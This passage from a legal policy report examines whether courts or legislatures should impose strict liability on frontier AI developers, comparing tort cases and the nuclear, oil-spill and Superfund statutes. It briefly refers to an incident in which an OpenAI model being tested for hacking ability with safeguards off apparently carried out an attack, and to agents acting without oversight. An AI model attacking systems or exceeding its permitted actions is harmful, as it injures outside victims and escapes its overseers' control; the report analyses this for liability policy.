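| *Langan*: liable | Yes | Yes, neighbouring farmers | No | Aerial crop sprayers |
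| *Klein*: liable | Yes | Partly, spectators at the show | Yes | Fireworks display companies |
| *Indiana Harbor*: not strictly liable | No, the car was in a railroad's yard | No, a railroad paid for the use of its track | No | Possibly all shippers of hazardous chemicals |
| *New Meadows*: not strictly liable | Yes, it ran the pipeline | Yes, a tenant using an oil stove | Apparently not | Gas companies |

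The clearest feature the successful cases share is the defendant's physical control of the activity. Each plaintiff sued whoever was driving the truck, releasing the gas, spraying the field or firing the shells. But the gas company in *New Meadows* also controlled its pipeline and was not held strictly liable, so control alone is not enough. OpenAI would meet the control condition in the Hugging Face incident.

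An innocent outsider can still lose, as Brown did. The victim's conduct also did not have to be perfect for a claim to succeed. Carol House was driving above the speed limit, but Rosellini saw no evidence that her speed had contributed to her death.

The destruction of evidence was one reason the courts imposed strict liability in *Siegler* and *Klein*, but the outcomes in *Luthringer* and *Langan* did not depend on it. An AI developer may have detailed logs of what its agents did, as OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack suggests, and a court would then worry less about proof. But the victim would have to obtain those logs from the developer through the lawsuit.

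Most of the successful cases concerned small trades working in one place at a time. Gasoline haulage is the exception, because trucks deliver fuel almost everywhere. According to Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, courts generally require an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, which he considers a mistake. Moran's way of counting would make the uncommonness requirement easier to meet for training frontier models.

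In all six cases, the judges imposed strict liability when they believed that careful people would still cause serious accidents, and refused it when they did not. That question is part of the legal test, but different things convinced them. In *Siegler*, a jury had already found no carelessness. In *Langan*, the judges relied on published articles about drift. In *New Meadows*, they decided that pipeline inspections, corrosion control and safety regulations could bring the danger below a "high degree of risk", even though some leaks would always happen. Seven years later, in *Klein*, the same court did not let a fireworks company avoid strict liability by showing that care reduced the risk. An AI developer would want the *New Meadows* standard, under which good testing and monitoring might be enough, while a plaintiff would want the stricter one in *Klein*.

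### How often plaintiffs succeed

Boston read roughly 100 decisions from about 35 years, concentrating on those after 1980, and found that plaintiffs rarely succeeded. He concluded that the doctrine was close to extinction. Courts in Washington, California and Alaska had applied it most aggressively, but even they were retreating from it.

He calls the main obstacle "the negligence barrier". A formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 illustrates it. A person who skips a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of an accident without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a $10,000 inspection would prevent a 1% chance of a $5 million spill. The expected loss is $50,000, so a company that skips the inspection is negligent. But if the only effective precaution costs $80,000, skipping it is not negligent, and a victim of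 the spill cannot recover damages under that rule.

Strict liability fills this gap, but Boston found that courts had made the gap very small. A plaintiff had to show that *P* and *L* were unusually high and that no amount of spending on *B* would fully succeed. He argued that plaintiffs in effect had to prove that they could not prove negligence. Judges usually rejected the claim before trial without hearing evidence on the point, because they assumed that care could make almost anything safe enough. They refused to apply strict liability to underground fuel tanks, sulphuric acid deliveries and a bleach factory's chlorine gas on this ground.

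When someone sues an AI developer, evidence of negligence may weaken the claim for strict liability. OpenAI restarted its tests after two alarms, which would be good evidence of negligence. But it also suggests that more care could have prevented the attack, and a judge following Posner would take that as a reason to refuse strict liability. A plaintiff can still include both claims in one lawsuit, as the switching line did.

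Most courts in Boston's cases define the activity broadly, as storing fuel in underground tanks, which care can make safe, rather than storing it in leaking tanks, which are dangerous by definition. In an AI case, a court could define the activity broadly as developing AI, or narrowly as testing a model's hacking ability with some of its safeguards off. Most of the courts that considered safety regulations also treated them as evidence that care can make an activity safe. If judges applied this reasoning to AI, a state law requiring safety tests could make that state's courts less likely to impose strict liability, unless the legislature said otherwise. Some courts have reasoned the other way, as in *Klein*, but an Illinois appeals court declined to follow that decision in a 1998 fireworks case.

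Blasting is the main exception to this record of failure. In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, Maine's highest court counted at least 41 states with some form of strict liability for blasting. The Dyers' floors had sunk and cracked during more than 100 blasts near their home, and their expert testified that blasting could cause such damage even within federal guidelines. The court overruled its own 1950 precedent, adopted the Second Restatement's six factors and sent the case back for the trial judge to apply them. It noted that blasters already had to carry insurance, so the change should not greatly increase their costs. The decision shows that a court can still change its mind, but Maine was joining a large majority of states, which the first court to add frontier AI could not do.

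Neither count measures a plaintiff's odds of winning. The Maine court counted states, and Boston described his cases as a sample. Reported decisions are also a biased record, because a company that is sure to lose has good reason to settle before a judge writes an opinion. For example, a blaster might settle in a state where strict liability for blasting is well established, and a survey of decisions would then miss the victim's success.

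A victim whose strict liability claim fails may still be compensated on other grounds. In *Bagley v. Controlled Environment* (1986), New Hampshire's highest court refused strict liability for chemicals that had contaminated a neighbour's soil and groundwater, but let the neighbour sue over a breach of the state's waste laws. Three of the four successes above came from the Washington Supreme Court, so they are better evidence of that court's approach than of how judges elsewhere would treat a new activity.

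## Should courts or legislatures decide?

American judges can add frontier AI development to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, but many lawyers think judges should leave such a large change to legislators. The classic statement of that view comes from England, where *Rylands v Fletcher* began the doctrine and the highest court later refused to extend it.

### Lord Goff's case for Parliament

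In *Cambridge Water Company v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed a Court of Appeal decision ordering a tannery to pay more than £1 million plus interest for contaminating a water source, because nobody at the tannery could have foreseen the damage. Until 1976, its workers regularly spilled small amounts of solvent on the concrete floor while refilling degreasing machines. At least 3,200 litres sank into the chalk below, though anyone would have expected the spills to evaporate. Some of the solvent travelled 1.3 miles to a borehole that the Cambridge Water Company had bought for the public supply.

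Lord Goff, who gave the main speech in *Cambridge Water Company*, considered whether English judges should develop a general rule of strict liability for very dangerous activities, as American judges had. He saw the appeal of making businesses pay for the injuries they cause as a running cost. But he thought such liability should normally come from Parliament. A statute can name the activities it covers, so that "those concerned can know where they stand", and it can set exact conditions. The Law Commission, which recommends law reforms, had warned in 1970 that a general category of "especially dangerous" activities would be uncertain and hard to apply. Goff reasoned that if the Commission would not recommend a statute on that basis, judges should be even more reluctant to create the rule themselves. Legislators were already writing detailed pollution laws, which left less for judges to do.

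According to The Independent, the decision dismayed environmentalists and pleased industry. Ten years later, in *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Bingham called Goff's argument a compelling objection to extending the rule. The judges also refused to abolish the rule, partly because Parliament might have passed laws on the assumption that it existed.

Goff's advice only partly fits the United States, where the general category he warned against has been in the Restatements since 1938 and many state courts have adopted it. The Law Commission's worry applies as much to a vague statute as to a vague ruling. A bill that imposed strict liability on "dangerous AI" without defining the term would leave developers just as unsure whether it applied to them.

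### Facts about a whole industry

Judges learn about an industry mainly from two sides that each want to win a case. A legislative committee can question developers, insurers and security researchers, and can commission a study before it acts. Kevin Frazier, who works on AI law at the University of Texas, has warned that judges and state governments lack the expertise to enforce AI liability consistently. Weil replies in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that governments do know little about managing AI risk, but that this is a reason to use liability. Regulators have to decide in advance which precautions developers should take, whereas strict liability leaves that decision to the developers, who know their models best and pay if they get it wrong.

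Weil's reply is a better argument against regulation than against legislatures, because a strict liability statute would have the same advantage as a court ruling. A judge would still have to decide whether developing frontier AI remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes care, which is a question about the whole industry. In the decisions Boston studied, judges usually answered this kind of question without hearing evidence.

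Courts could gather better information. Each side can call experts, and outside groups can file briefs, as twelve trade groups did in *Indiana Harbor*. Plaintiffs can also force a company to hand over internal documents and make its engineers answer questions under oath. Legislators can demand evidence too, but they don't have to do so before they vote. A trial is probably the better way to find out what went wrong inside one company, while a legislature is better placed to learn how often such failures happen across all companies.

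### Problems that resemble a spider's web

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts are badly suited to what he called "polycentric" problems. He compared these problems to a spider's web, where pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. If a government sets the price of aluminium, for example, it also changes the demand for steel, plastic and wood. Everyone with a stake in those materials would need a chance to argue their case, and each adjustment would change the case that others wanted to make.

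Liability for AI partly fits this description. Mackenzie Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, gave the US Senate an example on behalf of the Legal Priorities Project, a research group now called the Institute for Law & AI. If developers were strictly liable for harm that criminals do with stolen model weights, but not for harm done with weights the developers had published, a developer could avoid liability by publishing its weights. Arnold suggested that Congress could offer a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet stated conditions, or apply the rule only to the largest developers. A judge hearing one theft case might notice the problem but could hardly design a safe harbour for the industry.

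Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that strict liability may also lead a developer to hold back a feature that does more good than harm. The developer pays for the harm its models do to outsiders but cannot charge outsiders for all the good they do. For instance, a model that finds security flaws protects many people who never pay for it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it can take those benefits into account. A legislature could instead keep strict liability and offset the problem with a subsidy or a cap on damages.

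Fuller accepted that almost every lawsuit has some polycentric element, so his objection is a matter of degree. It also applies to negligence, where a court may have to decide whether a careful developer would have tested for longer, delayed the release or removed a useful feature. Under strict liability, the court leaves those trade-offs to the developer and mainly asks what caused the harm. Fuller's objection is therefore strongest against letting a court adopt strict liability and set its boundaries, and weaker once the rule is in place.

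### Surprise to defendants

Court rulings normally apply to past conduct, and in *Cambridge Water Company* the tannery nearly had to pay for solvent spills that had seemed harmless when they happened. The spills had ended by 1976, but Britain did not treat water with that much solvent as unfit to drink until the 1980s. The judgment records that the drafters of a new European convention on environmental damage had chosen not to cover old pollution. Goff thought it would be strange for judges to impose liability that legislators were deliberately avoiding.

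However, the House of Lords protected the tannery without Parliament's help by limiting the rule to the kinds of damage a defendant could have foreseen. Maryland's judges reduced the surprise by applying most of their rule on cheap handguns only to later sales. A court worried about fairness to AI developers could use either method.

Developers would also struggle to argue that the danger surprised them. Ramakrishnan notes that in June 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But a developer could not have known that a court would make it strictly liable, and it can't go back and buy insurance for last year's tests. This complaint has some force, but the six-factor test has been in print since 1977, so a developer's lawyers could have taken it into account.

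### Democratic authority

How much danger the public should accept in return for a useful technology is partly a political question, and voters can remove legislators who answer it badly. Federal judges serve for life. Most states hold elections to choose or retain at least some of their judges, but few voters follow tort rulings.

On the other hand, judges created most of tort law, including the negligence rule that would apply if they refused to extend strict liability. They also have to decide the case in front of them, and a judge who rules for the developer is deciding who pays, because the victim then bears the loss. In *Transco*, Lord Hobhouse said that safety regulation often does little for people who live near a danger, because the government may put a national need ahead of their interests and its rules do not usually deal with who pays for the damage.

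Supporters of the court route also point out that a legislature can overturn a ruling it dislikes, as Maryland's did within three years. They often add that legislatures are deadlocked or too open to lobbying. Weil, for example, has little confidence that Congress will act, given its record on technology. These arguments are in tension, because a legislature too divided to pass strict liability may also be too divided to repeal a court's version.

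Lobbying favours developers, because a handful of rich companies can organise against a ruling more easily than future victims, who do not yet know who they are, can organise for a statute. Gun makers, for example, got Maryland's legislature and later Congress to limit their liability. If that pattern holds for AI, legislators would correct a court that was too hard on developers sooner than one that was too easy on them. This is a modest reason for courts to act, but it assumes that judges resist pressure from industry, and in states with judicial elections companies can help pay for the campaigns.

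A court can also extend strict liability gradually. For example, it could hold a developer strictly liable for testing hacking agents with the safeguards off, without ruling on chatbots. If the ruling worked badly, a later court could narrow it. Arnold sees this gradual approach as a weakness, because courts limited to the facts before them may respond slowly. The statement asked Congress to impose strict liability for certain harms, including attacks on critical infrastructure and damage from models that act without human oversight. It also asked Congress to preserve state tort law, which could keep adapting as new kinds of harm appeared.

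### Caps, insurance and exemptions

*Transco* began with a burst water pipe at a block of council flats in Stockport. The water washed away part of an embankment and left a gas main unsupported. The gas company spent £93,681 on repairs and sued the council, which had not been careless. The claim failed because piping water to flats is an ordinary use of land.

Lord Hoffmann compared this with a 1991 statute that makes water companies liable when water escapes from their pipes, "however caused", even if a vandal or a storm was responsible. But gas suppliers cannot claim under it, so they have to insure their own pipes. Parliament had thus decided in advance whose insurer would pay. A judge deciding a dispute about one pipe could not easily have written such a rule.

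An exemption or a cap on damages leaves part of the loss with somebody else, and an industry with good lobbyists may be able to choose who bears it. If a much larger pipe belonging to the water authority had burst instead, an exemption would still have left the gas company with no claim.

Insurance is a stronger reason to prefer a statute for frontier AI. A catastrophe could cost more than a developer is worth, leaving victims with a court judgment the company cannot fully pay. The developer would also have less reason to guard against losses beyond the point of bankruptcy. A legislature can require insurance or a reserve fund before training begins. Courts and legislatures can also act together, as they did in *Klein*, where the court added strict liability to the legislature's insurance requirement for fireworks shows.

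### A power tool and a new kind of liability

Judges have changed tort law on this scale before. William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a home power tool that worked as a saw, drill and lathe. In 1957, a piece of wood he was shaping on it flew out and struck him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate screws. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer, which argued on appeal that he had notified it of his claim too late under warranty law.

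In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that the plaintiff's delay in notifying the manufacturer did not bar his claim. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it puts a product on the market and a defect in it injures someone. The American Law Institute included a similar rule in the Second Restatement of Torts in 1965. Most states had adopted some version by the end of the 1970s, usually through their courts. Many legislatures later restricted it with time limits and caps on damages.

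A state court can therefore change liability for a whole economy without a statute, and legislators can adjust the result afterwards. But Traynor had already proposed the idea in 1944, in a separate opinion about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle, and by 1963 courts had used warranty law to reach similar results for food and some other products. Greenman also had to prove a defect, which a victim of an abnormally dangerous activity does not have to do.

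In one respect, courts would have an easier job extending strict liability to frontier AI than Traynor had, because they could apply an existing test to a new activity rather than announce a new kind of claim. Weil thinks either courts or legislatures could take this step, but he accepts that it would significantly extend current law.

### A chatbot app as a product

Products liability reached AI in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after becoming attached to chatbots on the app Character.AI. She sued the company that made the app, and Google. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued software cannot be a product under products liability law because it is not a tangible good.

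Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Orlando, let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her ruling that the app was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in it rather than "ideas or expressions within the app". She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component supplier. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech.

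UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the decision as part of a significant shift in how judges think about software. That reading relies heavily on one trial judge's ruling, which had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true. Law professor Eric Goldman was more sceptical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope, but might also lead to enough lawsuits to destroy the AI industry.

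No higher court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Ramakrishnan writes that the parties agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases in January 2026, and that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Congress could answer that question in a sentence, and a proposed Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would do so by classifying AI systems as products.

Meanwhile, more people are suing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

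Ramakrishnan wants courts to keep developing the law in small steps, but within negligence. Negligence law now rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by a badly made AI sales agent may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan would require developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. If a model plainly malfunctioned, he would also let the jury infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. Victims would get some of the benefit of strict liability without judges having to classify AI development as abnormally dangerous. But a developer could still win by convincing the jury that it had taken reasonable care.

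### Federal judges and state law

Conway was a federal judge applying Florida law, as *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938) requires in suits between citizens of different states. When federal judges predict how a state's highest court would rule, they often choose the more cautious answer, as they did in most of the handgun cases. The Seventh Circuit explained this approach in *Todd v. Societe BIC* (1994), a case about a fatal fire that a young child started with a cigarette lighter. The court said that if one reading of Illinois law reasonably restricted liability and another greatly expanded it, it would choose the narrower one until the Illinois Supreme Court told it otherwise.

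This caution makes sense because federal courts cannot settle state law, but it favours defendants. If developers move most AI cases to federal court and federal judges keep predicting that state courts would not extend strict liability, state supreme courts will have few chances to extend it. *Garcia* shows that a federal judge can be bolder, at least in a products liability case.

A federal court can also ask a state's highest court to answer a question of state law, through a procedure called certification that nearly every state has. The federal judge waits for the answer and then applies it. Certification is optional for both courts. Maryland's highest court answered the handgun question, for example, while Louisiana's declined.

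Certification works best for pure questions of law. Whether an activity is abnormally dangerous depends on facts, such as how much risk remains after careful testing, so a state court might want evidence before answering. It could more easily decide whether the doctrine requires a link to land, or whether it covers stolen data.

A plaintiff can often avoid the problem by suing a company in the courts of its home state. The company then generally cannot move the case to federal court just because the plaintiff lives elsewhere. Several of the biggest developers have their headquarters in California, and many of the suits against OpenAI that Ramakrishnan lists began in that state's courts. An appeal there could reach the court that decided *Greenman*. California judges might still have to apply another state's law if the injury happened elsewhere.

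### The Trump administration's reliance on existing law

In September 2026, after AI leaders asked for help slowing development, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the government would not become a "liability shield" for them. Pringle (2026) reports in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that Bessent held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face incident. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that product liability should discipline AI companies, instead of a system of official approval for new models.

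By October both men were arguing that existing liability laws would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent had told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

Taken literally, Bessent's words describe something close to strict liability, but Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. If the administration wants developers to pay whenever their models cause harm, either courts or legislatures will have to change the law. Much of that law is state law, so the policy also depends on Congress not preempting it.

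Legal experts doubt that existing law covers agents that act on their own. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when no person chose to break in. It is also unclear whether the developer or the business using the agent would be responsible. According to Stanciuc, Weil warned that existing law might hold nobody liable when an agent does something a person could be prosecuted for. A careless developer may still be liable for negligence, but a victim can go uncompensated if nobody was careless or if nobody can prove who was.

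The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. But he objects to using liability as an argument against regulation, and thinks liability would be pointless without suitable rules. That probably goes too far, since negligence suits can succeed without any AI statute, but liability does have a weakness that changing the liability rule would not fix. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer that investigates its models' dangers and publishes the results may also give future plaintiffs evidence, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage it from investigating. He concludes that government bodies or independent experts need the power to make sure developers investigate and reduce the risks before anyone gets hurt.

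## Federal strict liability statutes and how they work

Congress has written liability rules for three industries whose accidents can cost billions of dollars. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 covers nuclear accidents. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA), often called Superfund after the fund it created, covers hazardous waste, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 covers oil spills. The waste and oil statutes impose strict liability. Lawyers often describe Price-Anderson the same way, but it removes the question of fault only after the worst accidents. Most of it concerns who must have money ready and what happens when the money runs out.

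### Nuclear accidents

In the 1950s the federal government wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, but a single accident could have bankrupted them. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that commercial nuclear power was generally thought from the beginning to need liability limits for utilities and reactor suppliers. In 1957 Congress set up a system in which companies bought private insurance and the government promised up to $500 million more, and it capped liability at the total of the two.

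For large reactors, the industry has since replaced the government as the second source of money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, gives the current figures in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance for harm outside its fence. If claims exceed that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the pool share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge can add about $7.9 million each. The most that victims can collect is therefore:

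$500 million + 95 × ($158 million + $7.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion

Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. The U.S. Code limits each reactor's yearly payment to $15 million before adjusting for inflation, or roughly $25 million today, so paying the full share would take more than six years, though the NRC can ask Congress to advance the money. If claims exceed the cap, Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary for "full and prompt compensation", but a later Congress would have to vote for that action.

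The insurance covers anyone who might be liable, not just the reactor's owner. If a faulty valve caused an accident, victims could sue the valve maker, but the same two layers of coverage would pay. This is called financial channelling. State law still decides who is legally responsible, but the money comes from the same source whoever that is. Some other countries go further and let victims sue only the reactor's operator.

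A victim may still have to prove negligence unless the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Under the U.S. Code, the NRC must find both a substantial release of radiation outside the site and substantial damage there, and no court can review its decision. The NRC decided that even the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania did not qualify. A declaration triggers waivers written into the insurance policies and indemnity agreements. The company can then no longer argue that it took care or that the victim was careless. It also cannot object that a claim is late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Act as having "imposed strict liability" on operators, but the text is narrower because the waivers depend on a declaration.

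Insurers quickly paid people small sums there, even without strict liability. Adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Contested claims took more than two decades to resolve, with the last lawsuit ending in 2003. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million.

The Price-Anderson Act borrows the injury law of the state where a nuclear accident happened, including its rules on causation, damages and who can sue over a death, unless that law conflicts with the Act. The lawsuit is still federal because, as the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained, amendments passed in 1988 created a federal claim. The Fifth Circuit applied the same idea to claims derived entirely from Texas law. State law has a smaller role in defining reasonable care. In a case against the utility Commonwealth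 Edison, described in a memo from the NRC (1994), a court held that federal safety regulations were the only measure of the company's duty. A company that complied with them could therefore defeat a negligence claim even if a jury thought it should have done more.

### Oil spills

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had argued about oil-spill bills for more than a decade, partly over whether federal law should override stricter state laws. In August 1990 it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep their own rules.

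The Oil Pollution Act applies when oil spills into American waters or there is a substantial threat of a spill. The "responsible party" is usually the owner or operator of a ship, or the company holding the lease or permit for an offshore well. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Pollution Act of 1990 (OPA)* describes the liability as strict and as joint and several, so a victim can collect the whole loss from any one responsible party. Responsible parties have to pay for clean-up, damage to property and natural resources, and lost profits. A hotel owner can claim for cancelled bookings even if no oil touched the hotel. The Act does not cover injuries to people.

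The main defences are an act of God, an act of war, and the conduct of an unrelated third party that the company took reasonable care to guard against. A company cannot avoid liability by blaming its own contractor, as an AI developer might try to do after hiring another firm to run its tests.

For an offshore well, the Act puts no limit on liability for clean-up costs but caps liability for other damages. The cap was $75 million in 1990, and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management raised it to about $167.8 million (BOEM 2023). BOEM's *Published Rules* lists no later adjustment as of July 2026. The agency has to raise the cap with inflation because a fixed cap would gradually shift costs from polluters to a public fund. Limits for ships depend on their size, and the U.S. Code sets the limit for onshore facilities at $350 million before inflation adjustments.

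The cap does not apply if the company, its employees or its contractors caused the spill through gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule. Nor does it apply if the company fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the clean-up. After the Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, BP said it would not rely on the cap, and a judge later found that it had been grossly negligent. BP's total bill, including fines, passed $60 billion.

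BP could afford that, but many drillers could not. Offshore operators must therefore prove in advance, with insurance or other guarantees, that they can pay between $35 million and $150 million, depending on the worst spill their wells could cause. The maximum is still lower than the damages cap.

Victims normally claim from the responsible party first. If it does not pay, they can claim from the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which then seeks repayment from the responsible party. The fund held $9.6 billion at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025). Most of its money came from a tax on oil, recently nine cents a barrel, which Congress let expire at the end of 2025. The Tax Adviser notes that the tax had lapsed twice before, once for 12 years. An AI compensation fund that relied on a temporary levy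 would also risk losing revenue if the levy lapsed.

### Hazardous waste

From 1942, the Hooker Chemical Company buried about 20,000 tons of chemical waste in Love Canal, an abandoned canal at Niagara Falls, New York. In 1953 it sold the site to the local school board for a dollar. Builders put up a school and houses, and by the late 1970s chemicals were seeping into basements. Hundreds of families had to leave. Federal waste law at the time dealt mainly with how companies handled new waste, not with who should pay for old dumps, and Congress passed CERCLA in December 1980.

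Four groups are liable when a hazardous substance is released or there is a threat of release: the site's present owners and operators, those who owned or operated it when the dumping happened, companies that arranged for the disposal, and hauliers that chose the site. A company can therefore owe money for waste that a previous owner left, although the law protects some buyers who investigated the site before they bought it. The other defences resemble those for oil spills.

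Liability under CERCLA, the 1980 Superfund law, also covers waste disposed of before the law passed. In *United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co.* (1986), a federal appeals court made a company pay for cleaning up drums of waste buried on a Missouri farm in 1971. Retroactive liability cannot make anyone more careful about what they have already done, but it provides money to deal with dangers that still exist. A similar AI statute could make a developer pay for harm from a model it released before the law passed.

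Congress removed the phrase "joint and several liability" from CERCLA during negotiations, but courts have still imposed it at sites where nobody can separate one company's pollution from another's. At those sites, the government can collect the full clean-up cost from one solvent company, which can then sue the others for their shares. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling that two railroads, which had owned a small part of a California site for part of the time, owed only 9% of its clean-up cost. Harm from AI could raise similar disputes if one company trained a model, another modified it and a third ran it.

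The statute covers clean-up and damage to natural resources, such as rivers and wildlife, but not compensation for people who became ill. An early Senate bill would have covered some of their medical costs, but its supporters dropped that provision to get a law passed. A person who blames a dump for a cancer therefore has to sue under state tort law.

Clean-up costs have no cap at most sites. Natural-resource damages are capped at $50 million, a figure that does not rise with inflation, but the cap does not apply after wilful misconduct or a knowing breach of safety rules. When the responsible companies cannot be found or cannot pay, the Superfund can cover the clean-up. Taxes on chemicals and oil help finance it, including 18 cents a barrel of oil in 2026, according to the IRS. In 1980 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to make risky industries prove that they could pay. In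 2018 and 2020 the agency decided that it did not need such rules for mining, chemicals, oil or electricity, so even a statutory insurance requirement can have little effect.

| | Price-Anderson | Oil Pollution Act | CERCLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm from nuclear material | Oil spill into American waters, or a substantial threat of one | Release of a hazardous substance, or the threat of one |
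| Liable party | Anyone liable under state law, with shared insurance paying | Ship owner or operator, or holder of an offshore lease or permit | Past and present site owners and operators, companies that arranged disposal, some hauliers |
| Covered loss | Injury, property damage, evacuation costs | Clean-up, natural resources, property, lost profits | Clean-up and natural resources |
| Defences | State-law defences, mostly waived after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence | Act of God, act of war, a stranger's conduct | Much the same, plus protection for some buyers |
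| Cap | About $16.3 billion per accident | Offshore wells: none on clean-up, about $167.8 million on other damages | Most sites: none on clean-up, $50 million on natural-resource damages |
| Source of money | Private insurance, then all reactor owners | The company, then the trust fund | The companies, then the Superfund |
| Effect on state law | Supplies most rules, within the federal cap | States can add liability | States can add liability, and their law covers injuries |

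### A loss of $50 billion

Suppose an accident poisons a stretch of coast, causing $20 billion in clean-up costs, $5 billion in damage to natural resources, $15 billion in lost property and profits, and $10 billion in losses from deaths and injuries. Assume that each statute applies to the accident, that the responsible company can pay whatever it owes, and that it did nothing to forfeit a liability cap. For simplicity, assume also that the nuclear scheme covers the whole loss.

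If a nuclear accident caused $50 billion in damage, the Price-Anderson Act would require insurers to pay $500 million and reactor owners to pay almost $15.8 billion. A company with one reactor would owe only about $166 million, the same amount per reactor as every other owner. Payment of the remaining $33.7 billion would depend on Congress.

Under the Oil Pollution Act, an offshore driller in this example would owe the whole $20 billion for clean-up and $168 million of the $20 billion in other covered damages. The trust fund would pay $1 billion, based on its 1990 limit per spill. The remaining $18.8 billion of covered damages would go unpaid under the federal Act, and the Act would not cover the $10 billion for deaths and injuries.

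CERCLA would make the companies responsible for the site pay $20 billion for clean-up and $50 million for damage to natural resources. The remaining $4.95 billion of that damage would go unpaid, and the statute would not cover the $25 billion of property losses, lost profits, deaths and injuries.

| Who pays | Nuclear | Oil | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible company or companies | $0.17 billion | $20.17 billion | $20.05 billion |
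| Insurers and other reactor owners | $16.09 billion | None | None |
| Public fund | None | $1 billion | None |
| Nobody under the statute | $33.74 billion | $28.83 billion | $29.95 billion |
| Responsible companies' total if a cap falls away | Cap stays | $40 billion | $25 billion |

Victims of the oil or waste accident could still sue under state law for some of the unpaid losses. The nuclear cap also covers state-law claims, and it applies no matter how careless the operator was.

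The result changes if the company can raise only $5 billion. The nuclear victims would still collect about $16.3 billion, because most of that money comes from other reactor owners. The oil victims and clean-up crews would get about $6 billion between them, including the trust fund's $1 billion. A capped scheme with enough funding can therefore pay victims more than unlimited liability would if the company goes bankrupt.

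### Disasters and deadlines

The oil and waste statutes followed disasters, but Congress passed Price-Anderson 22 years before Three Mile Island. It did so because the nuclear industry needed investment and wanted its liability limited first.

Accidents may later have helped tighten the nuclear rules. In 1975 Congress set each reactor's maximum contribution to the second layer at $5 million. In 1988, after Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, it raised the figure to $63 million. But the Act's coverage for new reactors had expired in 1987, so Congress had to revisit the Act anyway. It raised the contribution again in 2005 without a new disaster.

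Congress does not always legislate after a disaster. After Deepwater Horizon, members proposed raising or abolishing the cap on damages from offshore wells, but no such bill passed. The cap has risen since then only because officials adjusted it for inflation. Three enacted statutes also cannot show how many accidents led to no legislation. They fit a more modest explanation, in which an accident helps a bill pass mainly when the bill is already drafted, and an expiry date or an industry's need for protection can have the same effect.

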